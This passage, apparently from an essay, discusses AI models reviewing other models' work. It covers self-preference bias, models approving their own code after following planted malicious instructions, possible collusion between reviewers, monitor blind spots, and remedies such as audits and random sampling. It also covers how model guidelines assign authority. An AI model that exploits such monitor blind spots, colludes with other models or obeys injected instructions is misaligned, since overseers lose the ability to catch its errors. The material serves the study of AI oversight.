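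Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when they had just taken it. In one test, a model rated a randomly chosen working piece of code above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated the code in the same response that it wrote it in. In another, models were five times as likely to approve code they had written after following malicious instructions planted in the files. Simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

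A developer can easily avoid much of this bias by starting a new conversation for the review. This won't remove the blind spot, because the model still has the same beliefs. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when models rated actions by people or other models. A developer that tests a monitor only on stored examples of others' actions may therefore overestimate how strict it will be when reviewing its own work.

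Using diverse reviewers is another remedy. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models that set prices colluded less when there were more of them and their methods were more varied. But a model competing on price can gain by refusing to collude, while a reviewer usually can't. The studies by Lu, Hossain and Kohli are better evidence about review, and they suggest that diversity helps less than one would expect from the number of companies involved.

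Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody spends long enough with one company to adopt its way of thinking. Idowu and colleagues propose rotating AI overseers too, by changing the model or its setup, but they describe no test of whether this improves oversight. Rotation might make it harder for an agent to learn what a particular monitor overlooks. It would probably do little against shared mistakes. Replacing a human inspector removes the friendships the old one had formed, but a new model trained on similar data may have the same blind spot as the model it replaces. In the invented example, six mistakes would remain after every change of reviewer.

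Some experimental evidence supports penalties, though it again comes from pricing. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty for charging above the market average increased. An overseer has no equally simple way to measure whether a reviewer is too lenient. Idowu and colleagues also warn that models with similar training may behave alike without coordinating, so a penalty could punish agreement that is innocent or even correct.

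Outside audit has been tried in practice at least once. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. An audit can also look for mistakes that two models share, but only if the auditors check cases on which the models agree. If a developer saved time by sending people only the cases on which the models disagree, nobody would review the shared mistakes.

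Auditors should therefore also check a random sample of the work the AI reviewer approved. In the invented example, about 2% of approved tasks contain a mistake if the models share no mistakes, and about 6% do if they share half. A sample of 200 would contain about four mistakes in the first case and about 12 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. This works only if someone can recognise the mistakes, and Goel and colleagues expect that to become harder as models improve.

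### Whose direction should a model accept?

An AI reviewer that finds a real mistake may still have no right to order the other model to fix it. Estlund's objection to inferring authority from expertise applies to AI systems as well as to people. The companies that train the models have also written rules on whose instructions the models should follow.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and priorities that Anthropic wants its Claude models to weigh. Anthropic says it covers how Claude should help three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. According to Lawfare, the constitution's values take precedence over any other instruction from Anthropic or a user.

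The constitution allows an AI agent to fill one of these roles. If one copy of Claude divides a task among several others, for example, it acts as their operator or user, and they should treat its instructions accordingly. Claude should treat instructions from anyone outside these roles, human or AI, as information. An outside model that is excellent at finding security holes could therefore give Claude a good reason to change its code, but it would have no authority to order the change.

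OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, has a similar effect through what it calls a chain of command. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then instructions from the user. Text that the model quotes or receives from a tool has no authority by default, although someone in the chain can give it some. A second model's review would usually reach the first as this kind of text.

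Under both sets of rules, an AI reviewer gets its authority from a person or company that assigns it a role, much as Goss's clinic director could give orders about schedules because of his position. A developer can tell one model to stop whenever another objects. The objecting model doesn't need to know more than the other, and knowing more wouldn't give it this power without the developer's instruction. Basing authority on assigned roles helps protect against impostors, who could easily control a model that obeyed anyone who seemed to know more. It also leaves a person or company answerable for the reviewer's power.

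The constitution also says that Claude should show no special leniency when told to evaluate other models, including copies of itself. This rule addresses deliberate favouritism, but it can't make a model notice a mistake that it would also make. In Ansari and colleagues' study, both Claude models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, without knowing which answers were theirs.

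People might approve of AI systems checking one another just because two checks sound safer than one. To learn whether they accept such oversight for good reasons, a survey would have to tell them who trained both systems, how often the two make the same mistakes, and whether a person ever examines the work they agree on. Their answers may also depend on the error rate, since someone who would rely on a system that makes two mistakes in every 100 tasks might refuse one that makes six.
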